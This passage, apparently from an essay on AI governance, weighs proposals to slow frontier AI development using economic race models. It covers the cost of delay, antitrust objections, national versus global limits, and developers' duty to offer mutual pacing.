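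### Proposals to slow development

In September 2026 Dario Amodei proposed "pacing the frontier", or slowing the development of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions can catch up. According to Fudenberg and Koh, Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon supported the idea. More than 1,300 people had also signed a letter urging the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for such pacing.

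Judging by these models, evaluators inside each company would make secret racing harder, but they would be of little use if every company preferred to race openly. A speed limit that bound every developer would change that preference. In Gan's model, the White House Accord wouldn't slow the race, because it leaves each company free to choose its own speed.

A short delay by one company barely reduces the risk in this scenario. If one of Gan's three laboratories arrived six weeks later (Anthropic's recent training delay lasted at least that long), the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 74%. If all three did, it would fall to about 72%. Real delays may reduce the risk more if staff use them to fix known faults.

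Gan also describes a way to slow the race without a speed limit. If every laboratory immediately published all its discoveries about capabilities, none could get ahead, and each would have the same reason to slow down as under a common rule. But laboratories could withhold or delay some research, and foreign rivals could use whatever the laboratories published.

### The case against slowing down

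Fudenberg and Koh cite critics, including Cory Doctorow and Ben Horowitz, who warn that government intervention could mainly protect established companies and their profits. Gan's model has no prices, so it can't be used to assess this objection. In the model, the risk falls from 75% to 53% with two laboratories instead of three, so a rule that drove the third out of business would look like a success even if the other two then doubled their prices. Gan recommends treating agreements on safety and the pace of research separately from agreements on prices or output. It would also help if a public body set the limits and newcomers could realistically meet them.

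Another problem is that a national law can't bind foreign rivals. Chevalier warns that if the United States restrained its own AI industry, countries with more to gain from rapid growth might take greater risks. A national speed limit would then resemble one laboratory's restraint in Gan's model, and might achieve only part of what a worldwide limit would.

Slowing down also harms the public by delaying useful models. The 69-month takeoff is 51 months longer than the race. If the delayed models would have saved 2,000 hospital patients a year, about 8,500 people would die because of the delay. To save as many lives, the delay would have to cut the probability of a catastrophe that killed 100,000 people by at least 8.5 percentage points. Gan's baseline reduction is 69 points, but a developer whose risk was already 0.8% could reduce it by at most 0.8 points. The common rule in the model leaves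 out the deaths caused by delay because it maximises the laboratories' own profits.

### From incentives to duties

These models show how self-interested companies will behave, and which rules would change their behaviour. They don't show that the behaviour is justified. An economist might correctly predict that Sam will leave the valve out of his dam to save $500, but the villagers would still have the same complaint against him.

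Larkfield's directors can still use a model to explain why precautions are expensive. In Gan's baseline, arriving six months late costs one laboratory about 15% of its value. If Larkfield is worth $20 billion and programme A causes such a delay, the company loses about $3 billion, or 15 times the programme's yearly price, so the directors' refusal isn't surprising.

However, about $2.7 billion of that loss comes from Larkfield's lower chance of winning the prize. Its rivals' chances rise by the same amount, so this part is a transfer between companies, not a loss to society. The remaining $300 million is the cost of waiting, excluding any harm to patients. A fair comparison of programme A's costs and benefits should count the $300 million and the programme's price, but not most of the $2.7 billion. The directors could object if the prize would go to a more dangerous rival, but that is an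 argument about safety, and they would need evidence for it.

The two race models also differ on whether one developer's restraint reduces the danger. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the danger depends only on the most advanced AI, so if two firms are level and one slows down while the other races, the danger is the same as if both had raced. This assumption suits attackers who would use the most capable AI. In Gan's model, each laboratory adds its own danger, as with independent accidents, so one company's restraint always removes some. A developer that says its restraint would be useless has to show that the danger depends only on the most advanced AI.

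Even then, instead of slowing down alone, a developer could offer to pace for as long as its rival does and let an evaluator confirm that it is keeping its word. In the middle case of Fudenberg and Koh's model, both firms earn more by pacing together than by racing. If the rival refuses, the developer loses little, since it can go back to racing. It is hard to see what would excuse a developer from making this offer.

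The incentives for caution are weakest when the danger to the public is large but the danger to profits is small. If Larkfield is worth $20 billion, a model based only on its profits leaves out four fifths of the harm from its incident. Racing might be the only equilibrium for two such companies, even though the public would be much better off if they paced. Neither company would want an agreement to pace, so legislators would have to impose the limit. A speed that suits all the developers therefore isn't necessarily safe enough for everyone else.
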